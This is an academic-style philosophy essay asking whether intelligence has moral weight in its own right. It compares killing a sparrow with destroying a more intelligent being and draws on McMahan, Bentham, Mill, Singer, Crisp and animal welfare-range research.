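# Does Intelligence Matter Morally in Its Own Right? Killing a Sparrow and Destroying a Far More Intelligent Being

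## The comparison, the argument drawn from it, and the terms it needs

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions. Nearly everyone grants this status to human adults, most people grant at least some to dogs and birds, and hardly anyone grants it to a cup. Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a being moral status. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, point to the capacity to feel them. Kantians point to reason. Perfectionists think that exercising the higher capacities, including thought, is good in itself. Philosophers also disagree about whether status rises with such capacities (the graded view) or is equal for every being above some minimum (the threshold view).

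One person kills a sparrow for no reason. Another destroys a far more intelligent being, also for no reason. Most people would call the first act wrong and the second much worse. Does this difference show that the capacity to think matters morally in its own right, in addition to the capacity to suffer? The more intelligent being could be human, but it is better to leave that open, because species, family or fellow feeling might then explain why the second act seems worse.

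Writers used the sparrow as a measure of small worth long before moral philosophers did. In Matthew 10:29-31, Jesus tells his disciples that no sparrow falls to the ground without God, and that they are worth more than many sparrows. In Alexander Pope's *An Essay on Man*, God sees "with equal eye ... A hero perish, or a sparrow fall". Neither passage bases its view on intelligence, though a few lines earlier Pope remarks that a lamb due for slaughter would hardly skip and play if it had human reason.

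### The terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if there are reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, regardless of the effects on others. A stray dog, for example, has moral status if there is a reason not to kick it even when it has no owner and nobody is watching. Many authors use "moral standing" to mean the same thing, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan separates the two in *Suffering and Moral Status*. He imagines a simple creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memory, desire or expectation. There is reason to stop its pain for its own sake, so it has standing. Yet painlessly replacing it with an exact copy would make no difference, so McMahan holds that it lacks status, because only its experiences matter.

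Consciousness is subjective experience of any kind, such as hearing a note on a piano. David Chalmers explains in *Sentience and Moral Status* that a being is conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a burn. Chalmers warns that writers also use "sentience" to mean consciousness in general, and sometimes a bare response to stimuli, so two people who agree that "sentience is what matters" may hold different views. The distinction matters here because a being might be conscious without being sentient. The "Vulcans" in Chalmers's thought experiment, for example, perceive and think but feel no pleasure or pain.

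Intelligence is the capacity to reason, understand, plan and learn. A crow shows some when it works out how to reach food with a stick. This definition leaves open whether an intelligent being feels or experiences anything. Agency is the capacity to have goals and act on them, as a cat does when it stalks a bird. A person who asks whether her ambitions are worth having shows a richer form of agency. Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A broken wing lowers a sparrow's welfare. Value in its own right is value that does not come from usefulness or from effects on others. Someone who thinks a great painting is worth preserving on a planet nobody will ever visit again believes it has this kind of value.

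### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning from the two acts to a conclusion about intelligence runs as follows.

1. Harming the sparrow is wrong because of what the act does to the sparrow.
2. Destroying the more intelligent being is much worse.
3. It stays much worse when both victims can suffer equally and one sets aside the effects on others.
4. Nothing but the difference in intelligence explains what remains of the gap.
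5. So intelligence counts morally in its own right.

This is an argument by elimination. If the known causes don't fully explain the difference in the verdicts, the argument goes, intelligence must explain the rest. That conclusion is only as reliable as the list of known causes, since a cause missing from the list could explain the remaining difference instead.

Step 1 ensures that the two wrongs are of the same kind. If killing the sparrow were wrong only because of what it does to the killer, the difference in how wrong the two acts are would not measure anything about the victims. But Step 1 does not establish that feeling without any thought is enough for moral status, because sparrows think a little as well as feel.

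Steps 1 and 2 also don't quite match, because one is about harming and the other is about destroying. Harm includes lesser injuries, such as a twisted wing. A fair comparison needs the same act on both sides, so it should compare two deaths that are equally quick and equally painful.

Step 3 removes the pain of dying and the loss to bystanders, such as the grief of friends and the discoveries the brilliant being would have made for everyone else. It does not remove the victim's own loss. Two beings can have the same capacity for pain while one has far more ahead of it. In *Killing and Equality* (1995), McMahan sets out an explanation of this kind, which he calls the Harm-Based Account: killing an animal is less wrong than killing a person because the animal loses less by dying. If that is right, step 4 fails, because there is another explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns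 more generally that a much stronger reason to save a person than a rabbit is no evidence that the person has higher status, because a large difference in what each stands to lose could produce it even if their status were the same.

There is also a gap between step 4 and step 5, because step 5 follows only if step 4 means that intelligence explains the remainder directly. Intelligence might explain it only because intelligent beings can form long plans and so have more for death to interrupt. Intelligence would then matter as a cause of something else that matters.

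### What the conclusion could mean

"Intelligence counts in its own right" covers at least four claims, and a person can accept any one of them and deny the others.

The claim that intelligence matters morally in its own right may mean that intelligence is enough to give a being moral status, even if it feels nothing. Chalmers considers it at least arguable that intelligence, rationality and agency confer some status without consciousness. Kant's view is similar but distinct. He grounds dignity in autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, so a superb calculator with no ends of its own would not qualify. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on the moral status of AI systems, draws on John Rawls, a later Kantian, and contrasts personhood with sentience: "Where sentience demands moral consideration, personhood commands respect." It bases personhood on the ability to act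 from principles that people can justify to one another and the ability to form and pursue a vision of one's own good. On such a view, the sparrow and the more intelligent being might call for different kinds of treatment, and it would be a mistake to ask how many sparrows equal one person.

A different claim is that intelligence makes a being matter more, so that the sparrow already counts, but the same pain or loss matters more in a more intelligent victim. In a 2016 post on Econlib, the philosopher Michael Huemer sketched the curve he thought the economist Bryan Caplan must have in mind, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and the badness of pain on the vertical. The curve stays almost flat as far as the cow, rises about a millionfold somewhere between the cow and the typical human, and then goes almost flat again. The steep part makes the pain of billions of farm animals unimportant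 beside human pain, and the second flat part keeps Einstein's interests from vastly outweighing everyone else's. Huemer's sketch shows how much the claim's consequences depend on the shape of the curve, and the idea that intelligence adds weight does not by itself imply a steep rise in that particular place.

The claim may instead be about welfare, that intelligence makes the being's own life better. Understanding a proof or completing a thirty-year project may be good for the one who does it, beyond any enjoyment it brings. If so, the more intelligent victim loses more, and destroying it is worse, as breaking both of a man's legs is worse than breaking one. The two victims can still have equal moral status.

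Finally, a great mind may be valuable in its own right, as a great work of art may be, and something can have this kind of value without having moral status. Burning the last score of a masterpiece destroys something of worth, but nobody supposes that it wrongs the score. Likewise, the loss of a great intellect might make the world poorer without that fact giving anyone a reason to act for the intellect's own sake.

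Two variations on the case help to tell these apart. The first reduces what the victim loses. McMahan compares killing a cow that would have lived contentedly for ten more years with killing a person, without her consent, who would have lived less contentedly for one more week. He suspects that most people think killing the person is worse, although the cow has the stronger interest in going on living. Anyone who agrees cannot be relying on the size of the loss, and so needs something like the claim that the person matters more. The example does not isolate intelligence, however, because the victim is human and our loyalties to humans may affect our judgment. The second variation adds consent. If the intelligent being understands its situation perfectly and asks to die, the world still loses an equally remarkable mind. Anyone whose objection then largely disappears was not thinking of the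 mind as a masterpiece, since a masterpiece has no say in whether people may destroy it.

### Bentham's footnote

People who deny that intelligence matters morally in itself usually start from Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?" The question ends a long footnote in chapter 17 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), and the rest of the footnote complicates it.

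Bentham asks why the law has paid so little attention to the interests of animals. He answers that laws grew out of mutual fear, and the less rational animals had no means of making themselves feared. He thinks people may eat animals because the eaters gain by it and the animals are "never the worse". Animals have none of the drawn-out anticipation of misery that humans have, and death at human hands is commonly quicker than a natural death. People may also kill animals that trouble them, but he can find no reason at all for tormenting animals.

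He only then compares animals with slaves, whom the law had treated in much the same way. He writes that the number of an animal's legs is as poor a reason as the colour of a man's skin for abandoning a feeling creature to a tormentor. He then asks whether reason or speech could draw the line, and replies that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant, and that even if it were not, the question would still be whether it can suffer.

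So the famous question is about torment. If animals are never the worse for being dead, then a painless killing does nothing bad to the sparrow, and step 1 of the argument holds for hurting sparrows but not for killing them painlessly. Bentham does not discuss killing for no reason, since both killings he permits serve a human purpose, but his premise implies that such a killing, if painless, would not harm the sparrow. That premise is doubtful, because an animal that would have had a good summer loses the summer, whether or not it could look forward to it. McMahan accordingly holds that death usually does harm animals, though much less than it harms persons.

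The footnote also gives intelligence a subordinate role. Bentham holds that death is worse for humans partly because they can foresee it. Pope's lamb skips because it cannot foresee its slaughter. Intelligence matters here because it makes a further kind of suffering possible, and a hedonist can accept that without conceding any of step 5.

People still distinguish between hurting animals and killing them. McMahan observes that regulations let experimenters kill laboratory animals when an experiment is over but forbid them to inflict unnecessary suffering during it. He infers that most people think an animal's lower status weakens the reason not to kill it, but are much less sure that it weakens the reason not to hurt it. An argument about intelligence that starts from two killings may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that starts from two equal pains.

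### What "gratuitous" adds

Both acts in the comparison are gratuitous. In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Toby Svoboda defines a related idea, unnecessary harm, as harm where the agent's end is trivial or where a reasonable, less harmful means would have achieved it. Killing for no reason easily meets this definition.

The stipulation makes it easy to conclude that killing the sparrow is wrong, because when there is no reason for an act, even the slightest reason against it makes it wrong. The wrongness of killing a sparrow for nothing therefore shows at most that the sparrow's life or pain has some weight, not how much. To find out how much worse the other act is, we have to consider possible reasons for each act and ask whether they would justify it. McMahan uses this measure when he says that killing animals is less wrong than killing persons, in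 that it generally takes much less to justify it. For example, keeping birds out of a hospital kitchen might justify killing a sparrow, but it would not justify destroying a far more intelligent being.

A gratuitous killing also involves a cruel or callous agent, and some moral theories locate part or all of the wrong in that cruelty or callousness. Kant held that humans have no duties to animals, only duties regarding them. Svoboda explains that a direct duty is owed to the being itself, while an indirect duty concerns that being but derives from a duty to another being or to oneself. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant argued that cruelty to animals violates a duty to oneself because it dulls one's sympathy with their suffering, a disposition that serves morality among humans. As Samuel Camenzind shows in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* (2021), the resulting rules are fairly demanding.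 They allow slaughter only if it is painless and forbid working an animal beyond its strength, but they give no weight to the animal's interests in their own right. Svoboda defends a version in which the duty is to cultivate one's own virtue, and knowingly causing unnecessary harm is wrong because it erodes that virtue or produces a vice. Some virtue ethicists reach a similar conclusion without Kant's system by asking what the act shows about the person who does it.

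All of these views can condemn the sparrow's killer and reject step 1. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* gives the standard objection to Kant's version, which is that it implies that when people mistreat animals, the people are the ones wronged. The objection seems right about the ordinary case. Idly crushing a sparrow is cruel, unlike idly grinding a pebble to dust, and the obvious reason is that what happens to the sparrow matters to it. The vice consists in disregarding that. Kant has a partial reply, because he also condemned the wanton destruction of beautiful crystals, which have no welfare to disregard. This example does not rescue his account of cruelty, but it shows that wantonness can make an act look bad even without a victim, which may explain some of the revulsion at the sparrow's death.

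For this reason the two acts must have the same motive. If a bored man kills the sparrow and a sadist destroys the intelligent being, the moral gap between the acts may reflect only the difference between boredom and sadism. If both agents act on the same idle whim, whatever wantonness contributes is present in both acts. A virtue ethicist may answer that the whims cannot really match, since destroying a brilliant mind on a whim takes a more depraved person than killing a bird on one. But that person is presumably more depraved because he disregards something more important, and then the victim's importance explains the depravity and cannot be a product of it.

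McMahan has an example that shows how our judgement of a person can differ from our judgement of his act. Two thieves steal to enrich themselves. One takes an object worth $1,000, and the other takes one that he believes is worth $1,000 but that is worth only a dollar. Their characters are equally bad, but the theft of the one-dollar object is objectively less wrong. A similar case involves the sparrow. Suppose someone idly presses a button, knowing that it will painlessly kill whatever is in a sealed box and that the box holds either a sparrow or the far more intelligent being. His motive and beliefs are the same whichever it holds. If his act still seems much worse when the box turns out to have held the more intelligent being, his cruelty cannot explain the difference, so the explanation has to be what was in the box.

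## Whether the more intelligent being can suffer more or has more to lose

The simplest explanation for why the contents of the box matter is that the same act harms one victim more than the other. An intelligent being may suffer more from an injury and lose more by dying. A broken finger is worse for a pianist than for a singer, but that doesn't mean pianists matter more than singers. If intelligence works the same way, it makes some harms larger but doesn't matter morally in its own right, and step 4 of the argument fails.

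### How intelligence changes suffering

McMahan describes three ways in which intelligence can affect how bad an episode of pain is. First, pain takes attention away from other things. A person in severe pain can't finish her work or enjoy a conversation, while a very simple creature misses only some passive pleasures. Second, pain can spoil the years that follow it. McMahan's example is childhood sexual abuse, which can turn an otherwise unusually happy life into a miserable one. Less of the damage carries over in a creature whose mental life hardly connects one month with the next. Third, a being that understands its pain may suffer more or less because of what it understands. Someone who thinks an ache is a sign of cancer is worse off than someone who thinks it came from gardening.

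Some suffering is impossible without understanding. A prisoner whose guards make him crawl may feel little pain, but he understands that they mean to humiliate him. A sparrow can't feel that humiliation, or the grief of a person who realizes he will never finish his book.

Understanding can also relieve suffering. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) held that, other things being equal, it is worse to cause pain to an animal than to an adult human, because the adult can think past the pain to what lies beyond it, whereas for an animal or a baby there is nothing but the pain. A woman having an injection knows why she is having it and that it will be over in a second, while a dog at the vet's doesn't know either of these things.

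In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, Jason Schukraft examined these effects one mental ability at a time. He found that most of the abilities could make suffering either worse or milder. An animal that can think about the future can dread a pain, but it can also look forward to the end of one. A being with a sense of justice may find a pain worse because it is undeserved, or easier to bear because there is a good reason for it. The ability to direct one's attention seems mainly to reduce suffering. Schukraft concludes that "cognitive sophistication" is a loose collection of largely independent traits, so there is no reason to expect suffering to rise or fall steadily with it. He thinks a wider range of emotions probably does make more intense experiences possible, since fear or grief can add to a bodily pain. But a being could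 be far better than us at reasoning without having a wider range of emotions.

The experimental evidence that Schukraft cites comes mostly from humans. Anxious anticipation can make people more sensitive to pain, and people rate pain as more severe when they think it is unjust. People who are better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli tend to be less sensitive to pain in the laboratory. These findings compare people with other people, or with themselves in a different state of mind, so applying them to sparrows requires a further inference.

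If the inference is sound, the sparrow's pain may be especially bad. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar, whom Schukraft quotes, suggests that pain may be worst for creatures with only a rudimentary sense of time and self. They may be able to dread and remember pain, but not to expect it to stop or to think about something else. Schukraft thinks that many birds and mammals could fall into this group. *Animals suffer too*, a reply to Akhtar, disputes her claim that animals' physical pain is worse than ours, and argues that the human intellect sometimes increases suffering and sometimes reduces it.

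The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, writing for Boing Boing (2011), gives a different reason to doubt that cleverer animals suffer more. He argues that animals learn from pain not to repeat whatever injured them. A clever species can often work out what is dangerous, so it may need less pain, while an unintelligent one may need a "massive wallop" to learn the same lesson. Dawkins offers this only as a possibility, but he firmly concludes that there is no general reason to think other animals feel pain less acutely than humans do. Schukraft calls the argument about learning "entirely speculative", because how well an animal learns may depend on how regularly pain follows an action, and not on how much it hurts.

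Other evolutionary arguments reach different conclusions. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey animals may have evolved a higher tolerance for pain, or they may just have become good at hiding it. Humans, who can cry out and get help, may have evolved worse pains than related species. Many such explanations are possible, and they are hard to test. This reasoning is most useful for setting rough limits on how intense pain can be. A feeling too faint to notice would not move an animal to do anything, and constant agony would leave it too distracted to survive. So a sparrow's worst pain is unlikely to be very faint.

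In a post on Econlib, Huemer takes the opposite view to Dawkins. He suggests that consciousness comes in degrees, that a pain is worse the more conscious it is, and that the creatures we think of as less intelligent are generally less conscious. If so, less intelligent creatures generally feel milder pain, but intelligence itself still adds no moral weight. To support the claim that more conscious pains are worse, Huemer points out that a pain becomes less bad when we divert our attention from it. But this supports Thomson's view at least as much, because a creature that cannot divert its attention has to go on feeling the pain in full. The claim that sparrows are less conscious than we are therefore needs separate evidence, and Huemer himself says only that it is reasonable.

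Rethink Priorities later tried to put numbers on such differences. Researchers led by the philosopher Bob Fischer estimated the "welfare range" of eleven farmed species, meaning the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time. They set the human range at 1, reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits, and lowered each figure to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) gives a median of 0.515 for pigs and 0.332 for chickens, the only bird on the list. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90 per cent interval for chickens of 0.002 to 0.869. The researchers assumed hedonism, and they call the figures placeholders. They think rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not by much more.

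Fischer later edited a book about the project, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). In his announcement, *New Open Access Book*, he said the main result was that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. Tatjana Višak (2022) goes further, arguing that all species have the same capacity for welfare, however much their cognitive abilities differ. One chapter of Fischer's book tries to refute her arguments.

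Nobody can directly check these figures, and we can learn nothing from them about beings more intelligent than humans. But they give little support to the idea that a bird's pain is trivial beside a human's. Step 3 already sets aside differences in suffering, so those differences can't explain the gap that remains, though differences in what each victim loses by dying might.

### What death takes away

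A painless death involves no suffering, so it is not obvious how it can harm the one who dies. Epicurus argued that it can't, because by the time death comes there is nobody left to harm. The usual answer is the deprivation account, whose modern form comes from Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel argues that if death is bad at all, it is bad because of the good things it deprives us of, and that a misfortune need not affect how anyone feels at the time. The account applies to sparrows as well as to people.

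In its simplest form, the account measures the badness of a death by comparing the life the victim had with the longer life it would otherwise have had. An embryo that dies loses more years than anyone else, so the account implies that its death is worse than a twenty-year-old's, which few people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death mentions the related doubt that something can deprive us of a good without harming us. Someone who walks past a lost banknote without seeing it misses a benefit, but hardly anyone would say he was harmed.

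McMahan's answer is the idea of a time-relative interest. The strength of this interest depends on how much good the future holds and how closely the being is psychologically connected to the later self who would enjoy it. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits all make such connections. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) illustrates the idea with the early embryo, which has no mental life and so no psychological connection to the adult it might become. It therefore has no time-relative interest in that adult's life. A newborn has a slight connection, so death harms it slightly.

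Intelligence matters here only because it affects how much a being has at stake in surviving. A being that remembers, plans and carries out long projects is more closely connected to its future self than one that does little of this, so it has more at stake. But a less connected animal still has something at stake. Andy Lamey uses McMahan's idea to argue that death can harm animals even if they have no desires about the future and no conception of themselves as lasting through time.

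Peter Singer instead bases the distinction on whether a being can have preferences about its own future. In *Practical Ethics* he argues that a person who wants to go on living has plans and hopes for years ahead, and that killing her thwarts nearly all of them. A being that is sentient but cannot think of itself as having a future has no such preferences. Singer calls such a being replaceable, because its death is a loss of pleasant experience that the pleasure of an equally happy creature taking its place may make up for.

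McMahan accepts that his imagined creature without memory or desire is replaceable, but not that adult mammals are. He thinks that mammals matter in themselves and that we cannot swap one for another, because they remember and want things. The sparrow probably belongs with the mammals, since Schukraft reports some disputed evidence that birds can remember particular events and anticipate others. Even if the sparrow were replaceable, that would not excuse its killer in our example, because he provides no other sparrow to enjoy the summer it would have had.

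### The two deaths in numbers

Made-up numbers help to show how much of the gap between the two deaths these accounts can explain. Suppose that welfare comes in units and that psychological connection runs from 0, for no connection, to 1, for the closest possible. Years left times welfare per year gives the total loss, which is what the simple deprivation account measures. Multiplying that by the connection gives the strength of the time-relative interest. (A fuller calculation would discount each year separately, because we are usually more closely connected to ourselves tomorrow than in ten years' time, but an average is enough here.)

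| Victim | Years left | Welfare per year | Connection | Total loss | Time-relative interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| More intelligent being | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 500 | 400 |
| The same being with one day left | 1/365 | 10 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

With 50 years ahead of it, the more intelligent being loses about 83 times as much as the sparrow on the simple account, and its time-relative interest is nearly 670 times as strong. Someone who thinks the second killing is much worse can therefore explain why without giving intelligence any moral weight.

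Much of the difference isn't even caused by intelligence. The intelligent being has almost 17 times as many years left, and a giant tortoise could have the same advantage over a sparrow. If both victims had three years left and enjoyed two units of welfare a year, only their connections to the future would differ. The intelligent being's interest would then be 4.8 and the sparrow's 0.6, making the former eight times as strong. The five-to-one difference in welfare per year depends on the assumption that a more intelligent life is better, perhaps because it contains higher pleasures or because understanding is good in itself. Višak would not accept that assumption.

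Now suppose the intelligent being has one day to live and the sparrow still has three years. If killed, the sparrow would lose about 220 times as much welfare as the intelligent being would. Even after discounting for the sparrow's weak connection to the future, its interest in surviving is about 22 times as strong. On both accounts, killing the sparrow does more harm, but most people would probably still think it worse to destroy the intelligent being.

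A defender of the loss account could try to change this result by choosing other numbers. The sparrow's connection to its future would have to fall below 0.005, so that it lived almost entirely in the present, or the intelligent being's last day would have to be worth about 110 of the sparrow's days instead of five. Neither assumption is absurd, and a great mind might experience a great deal in a day. But then we could repeat the example with a minute left instead of a day. As long as the sparrow has some real stake in its future, it loses more than the intelligent being does if the intelligent being has little enough time left. Anyone who thinks destroying the intelligent being is worse, however little time it has left, is relying on something other than the size of the loss.

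### The cow and the person with a week to live

McMahan makes the same kind of comparison with more familiar victims, a contented cow with ten years left to live and a less contented person with a week left. Ten years is more than 500 weeks, so if a week of the person's life is worth no more than a week of the cow's, she has the greater stake only if the cow's connection to its future is less than one five-hundredth as strong as hers. McMahan still thinks killing her without her consent is worse than killing the cow.

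In McMahan's second case, a twenty-year-old will die within twelve hours unless she gets an organ transplant. The surgeons could take the organ from a young pig with about ten years left to live. Or they could secretly kill a terminally ill man who has a few days left, no friends or relatives, and no important project that he could finish. He has refused to let them do this. The pig would lose more by dying, and the man's organ is slightly more likely to work. McMahan thinks the surgeons ought to kill the pig.

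Both cases depend on comparing the sizes of two losses, which someone could always dispute. Another of McMahan's examples avoids this problem. A woman's remaining life will unavoidably contain much more that is bad for her than good. She understands this and wants to live anyway. Killing her painlessly might not harm her, and might even benefit her, but it would wrong her. Since the rest of her life would be bad for her on balance, the loss account cannot explain why killing her is wrong.

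McMahan also observes that the law and ordinary opinion treat murdering a fifty-year-old as no less wrong than murdering a thirty-year-old, although the younger victim usually loses far more. He concludes that the wrongness of killing people does not depend on how much they lose. According to a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a requirement of respect governs the killing of persons, however strong or weak their time-relative interests are.

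A defender of the loss account could reply that McMahan has counted lost welfare but not thwarted preferences. The woman wants to live and the dying man refuses to be killed, whereas the cow and the pig have no preferences about next year. This is Singer's explanation of why killing persons is especially bad, and on it intelligence still matters only because it makes such preferences possible. The reply works well for the woman with the bad future but less well for the dying man, whose wish for a few more days would have to outweigh ten good years for the pig. If his wish is one consideration among others, it isn't clear why it should outweigh so much. If instead his refusal is decisive however little he stands to lose, the defender is no longer measuring losses and has adopted something very like McMahan's requirement of respect.

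The defender might instead explain the judgements away. Everyone is safer, and feels safer, in a society where doctors may not kill patients who are near death, so there is good reason to teach a strict rule against killing persons, however long they have left to live. People who have learned the rule will still feel bound by it in invented cases where nobody else would ever find out. This would explain why we don't consider murder less wrong when the victim is older, even though many people would give a scarce organ to the younger of two patients. It would also explain why the rule leaves out cows, which can't be frightened by a change in hospital policy. What looks like a perception of the person's greater worth could therefore be a habit that exists because it is useful. This explanation is plausible, but it could be offered just as well if persons did matter more, so it weakens McMahan's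 evidence without refuting his conclusion.

Finally, the defender could accept that killing the cow is worse and blame our reluctance to say so on prejudice. This is consistent, but the same reasoning implies that killing a healthy, cheerful person of thirty is much worse than killing a gloomy one of fifty. In *The Wrongness of Killing*, Rainer Ebert (2016) rejects accounts based on harm to the victim, partly because he thinks they get comparisons between killings wrong. Yet he doesn't rank persons above animals. He argues that killing a person is wrong because she is a conscious subject, and that killing many animals is wrong for the same reason and not normally easier to justify.

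So agreeing with McMahan about the cow does not by itself show that intelligence is the factor missing from the loss account. In his cases, the victim whose killing seems worse is always human and has not agreed to die. Refusing to die takes some intelligence, since a patient has to understand what death is and have a view about it. But greater intelligence beyond that doesn't seem to matter. It would be just as wrong for the surgeons to override a bus driver's refusal as a brilliant physicist's.

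## Whether thinking and knowing have value of their own

The numbers for the two deaths depended on the assumption that a life full of thought is better for the one who lives it than a sparrow's life. Some people defend this assumption by arguing that thinking brings a better kind of pleasure, and others by arguing that understanding something is good even if it brings no extra pleasure.

### Mill's judges

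Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Beaumont's *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* describes a simple version of this view, on which a pleasure's value is proportional to its intensity multiplied by its duration. An hour of a sparrow's pleasure in a dust bath is then worth as much as an hour of a person's equally intense pleasure in a symphony. The historian Thomas Carlyle called this sort of hedonism a "philosophy of swine".

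John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. His test is to ask people who know two pleasures well and can enjoy both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. Mill thinks such judges clearly favour a life that uses their higher faculties. He says few people would agree to become an animal in return for a full allowance of an animal's pleasures, even though a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and probably suffers more acutely. If a pig or a fool disagrees, Mill says, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

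But none of Mill's judges has ever been a sparrow. Someone who has enjoyed a meal, a warm bath and a symphony can compare three human pleasures, but she does not know what it is like to fly, or whether a sparrow's life lacks anything from the sparrow's point of view. Mill also makes it hard for a judge to dissent. He admits that many people give up intellectual pleasures as they get older, but he believes they have already lost the capacity for them, which disqualifies them as judges. A woman who read philosophy for twenty years and now calmly prefers gardening and sleep looks like a competent judge who disagrees with him. To disqualify her, he would need independent evidence that she has lost a capacity and not just changed her mind.

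Singer offers a repair in *Practical Ethics*. He imagines turning into a horse, with all and only a horse's experiences, and then back into a human. He then imagines entering a third state, in which he remembers exactly what each life was like and chooses between them. He thinks the chooser would generally prefer the life with more self-awareness, more rationality and a wider range of possible experiences.

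This supplies the missing experience, but the chooser still needs some standard for comparing his two sets of memories. A horse has no opinion on whether horses live better than humans, so the chooser must reflect on both lives much as a human would, and he will probably value what reflective beings value. If we take those values away to make him impartial, he may have no reason left to choose either life. He may also dread losing abilities that a horse never misses. Mill's explanation of the judges' preference raises the same doubt, since he attributes it above all to a sense of dignity. People might refuse to become pigs because they would find it degrading, and their refusal would be little evidence of how well a pig's life goes for the pig.

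Even if the judges are right, critics have long argued that Mill must still explain what makes the higher pleasures higher. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* explains, if they are simply more pleasant, intensity and duration already account for the difference. If they are better because they are nobler, Mill seems to have accepted a good other than pleasure. Only the second answer would support the view that thought has value of its own.

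### Haydn and the oyster

In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), Roger Crisp returns to a case from his earlier book on Mill. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on earth, and an angel offers it a choice of two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes.

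Suppose that Haydn gets 10 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets a thousandth of a unit.

| Life | Pleasure per year | Years | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haydn | 10 | 77 | 770 |
| Oyster | 0.001 | 77 | 0.077 |
| Oyster | 0.001 | 770,000 | 770 |
| Oyster | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The oyster's life equals Haydn's in total worth at 770,000 years and exceeds it after that. Making Haydn's life a thousand times more pleasant only delays this to 770 million years. In general, if Haydn's life is worth *H* in total and the oyster's life gains a constant *r* every year, the two are equal after *H*/*r* years, which is finite for any finite *H* and any *r* above zero.

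Counting thought as well as pleasure does not make Haydn's life better than an oyster life of any length if we still add everything up in the same way. Suppose we add 10,000 units for the value of Haydn's music and of his understanding of it. His total rises to 10,770, and the oyster overtakes him after 10.77 million years. To prefer his life however long the oyster lives, one has to reject simple addition.

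One could hold that the oyster's later years are worth less than its earlier ones. If its first thousand years are worth 1 unit and each further thousand half as much as the thousand before, the total never reaches 2. But the oyster's pleasure feels the same in the last year as in the first, and the oyster does not get bored. The same rule applied to pain would imply that an endless headache is never twice as bad as its first thousand years.

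One could instead agree with Mill that some pleasures outrank others regardless of quantity. Ben Davies points out in *Rethinking ‘Higher’ and ‘Lower’ Pleasures* that Mill's claim has more than one reading. On the stronger reading, we would not trade the smallest amount of a higher pleasure for any amount of a lower one, so a few bars of a quartet would be worth more than a million years of the oyster's pleasure. It is easier to believe that a whole life of higher pleasures outranks any amount of lower ones, but that a few bars do not. However, we can picture a long series of lives between Haydn's and the oyster's, each slightly less rich than the one before it and much longer. If each life is better than the one before it, the oyster's is the best of all. So anyone who prefers Haydn's life must think that at some step a slight loss of richness outweighs any gain in length, and it is hard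 to say where that step would be.

Crisp thinks a hedonist can accept such a break. He describes a woman who enjoys ice-cold lemonade and has just read *Pride and Prejudice*. She says no amount of lemonade could make up for losing what she enjoyed in the novel, such as its wit. The reading is still good for her only because she enjoys it. If Crisp is right, someone can choose Haydn's life without holding that thought has value apart from enjoyment. He also considers a harder case for his view, in which the angel changes the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. He accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for the soul.

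Some people accept the simple sum and choose the oyster. They can point out that nobody can really imagine a million years. We probably picture ourselves in the bath, longing to get out, which the oyster never does. But a similar sum applies to sparrows. By the earlier figures, a sparrow killed with three years left loses 6 units, so the deaths of 129 sparrows would take away slightly more than Haydn's whole life contained. This sum also assumes that we can add up the losses of different animals, so someone could reject it and still accept the sum for a single oyster.

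### Knowledge that brings no extra pleasure

Haydn enjoyed his work, so his case doesn't show whether thought has value apart from the enjoyment of it. The philosopher W. D. Ross tried to separate the two in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two states of the universe with equal virtue, equal pleasure, and the same allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. In one of them, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this one was better. This judgment supports his claim in an earlier chapter, *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, that pleasure is not the only thing in life we think good in itself.

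Crisp's version compares two people instead of two worlds. P writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries, and enjoys doing so. Q spends her whole life connected to a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences. Q's life is just as pleasant, but she has discovered nothing. Most people think P's life is better, and Crisp, who defends hedonism, admits that this is a serious objection to it.

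Henry Sidgwick gave the classic hedonist reply in *Methods of Ethics*, which predates both examples. He grants that a man may prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction, but argues that such a man wants his mind to stand in a certain relation to the world and does not value the experience of knowing for itself. If he later found out that his "truth" was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly, even though his experience would have been the same.

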